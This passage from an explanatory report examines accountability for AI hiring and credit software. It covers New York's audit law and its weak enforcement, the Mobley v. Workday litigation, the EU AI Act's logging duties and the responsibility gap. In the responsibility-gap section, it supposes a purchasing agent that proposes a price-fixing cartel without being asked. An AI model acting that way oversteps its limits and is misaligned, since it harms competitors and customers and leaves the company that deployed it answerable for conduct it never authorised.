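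Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires this kind of outcome test for some hiring software. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may report that the tool selects one group at half the rate of another and keep using it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

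In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify.

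The penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they matter only if someone looks for violations. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had also relied on complaints and received only two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since a rejected candidate seldom knows which software the employer used or how it treated other candidates.

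### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over such software concerns Workday, whose customers use its programs to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and, according to the complaint, got none of them. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

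Workday is not the employer, so the court had to decide whether the company could be liable at all. The law firm Akin explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* that Workday could count as the employers' "agent" because the employers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin went further under California law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she ruled that Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not its customers are liable.

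The same ruling allowed a claim about indirect signs of disability to proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the software can screen people out because of gaps in their employment history, which may reflect illness. A test that changed only an applicant's stated disability would not detect this. Workday denied the claims and said that its tools consider only job qualifications and that it rigorously tests them for harm to protected groups.

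The plaintiffs will not see all of those tests. Three weeks earlier, a judge had ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A company that audits only through lawyers may therefore keep bad results out of court, but it will also struggle to cite good ones.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to reject the wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the group, and that each customer switches on and configures the features itself. A log of which features were active for each application could resolve much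 of that dispute. The court will hear the matter on 9 March 2027, according to Mills. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it screens job applicants or assesses individuals' creditworthiness. Such software must log events automatically. The company using it must keep the logs for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee the software and tell the people affected that it is being used. Those people may ask for an explanation of the software's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

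The Act's high-risk list does not cover the packaging contract or trade credit for an incorporated company, but it probably covers credit for a sole trader. The EU's data protection law already limits fully automated decisions with significant effects on individuals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit rating. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. An explanation that a language model composed afterwards would meet this standard only if it described them accurately.

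The United States has no general federal law on AI decisions, but older laws apply to them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a business refused trade credit can request the reasons in writing within 60 days. The supplier must then give the main reasons it actually used.

Federal agencies have retreated from outcome comparisons. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the federal employment regulator in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its effects on a group. Private plaintiffs can still rely on this theory, as Mobley does. Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination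 claims, according to Mills. The FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal scheme.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for a harm. People are responsible for an action only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that learns acts on rules its makers did not write and its operator cannot predict. If a purchasing agent proposes a price-fixing cartel without being asked to, the developer and the company may both lack the knowledge and control needed to be responsible, and punishing the agent makes no sense.

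The usual reply is that whoever deploys the agent is responsible for what it does. The company chose the software, gave it a goal and a budget, and keeps the profit. It may not have foreseen the cartel, but it knew it could not fully predict the agent's actions. Employers likewise ordinarily have to compensate people harmed by an employee's negligence at work, even if they could not have predicted the mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied much the same reasoning to a chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages.

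FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson takes this position too. At a Reuters event in September 2026, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports the remark in *A view from DC*, along with Ferguson's view that "audit trails tell the real story", and concludes that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and which limits applied. Brinsa adds that no rule, statute or court ruling yet supports Ferguson's position.

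But Ferguson does not hold the maker of a tool liable for every misuse. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, and the agency set aside the resulting order in December 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the result a dual approach, in which the FTC pursues companies that make false claims about their AI but has curtailed cases about what the products can do.

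The reply works well for compensation but less well for blame. A customer can be compensated without anyone having done wrong, but many criminal laws require intent. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that US hacking law is poorly suited to autonomous agents because it applies to people who intentionally access a computer. Matthias's gap is real for crimes that require intent, unless legislators close it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Congress is drafting bills.

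In business, the more common difficulty is that several people contributed to a decision and each can point to another. Workday points to the employers who configured its software, and an employer could point to Workday's scores. The company that awards the packaging contract should answer to outsiders in every case, then use the log to find out what went wrong inside:

| What the auditor finds | Who should answer within the company |
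|---|---|
| Weights that nobody can justify | The board, which approved them |
| A scorer that misreads accurate reports | The team that chose and tested it |
| An agent that replaced an earlier score | Whoever gave it permission to do so |
| An override of the floor in favour of B | The reviewer and the second person who consented |

The company may also have a claim against a vendor that promised accurate scores.

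Without such a division, the blame tends to fall on the reviewer, whose name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A purchasing manager who had four minutes for the file and no access to the inspection report could not have noticed a wrong score for B's factory. The log should therefore also record how much time the reviewer had and which documents were available.
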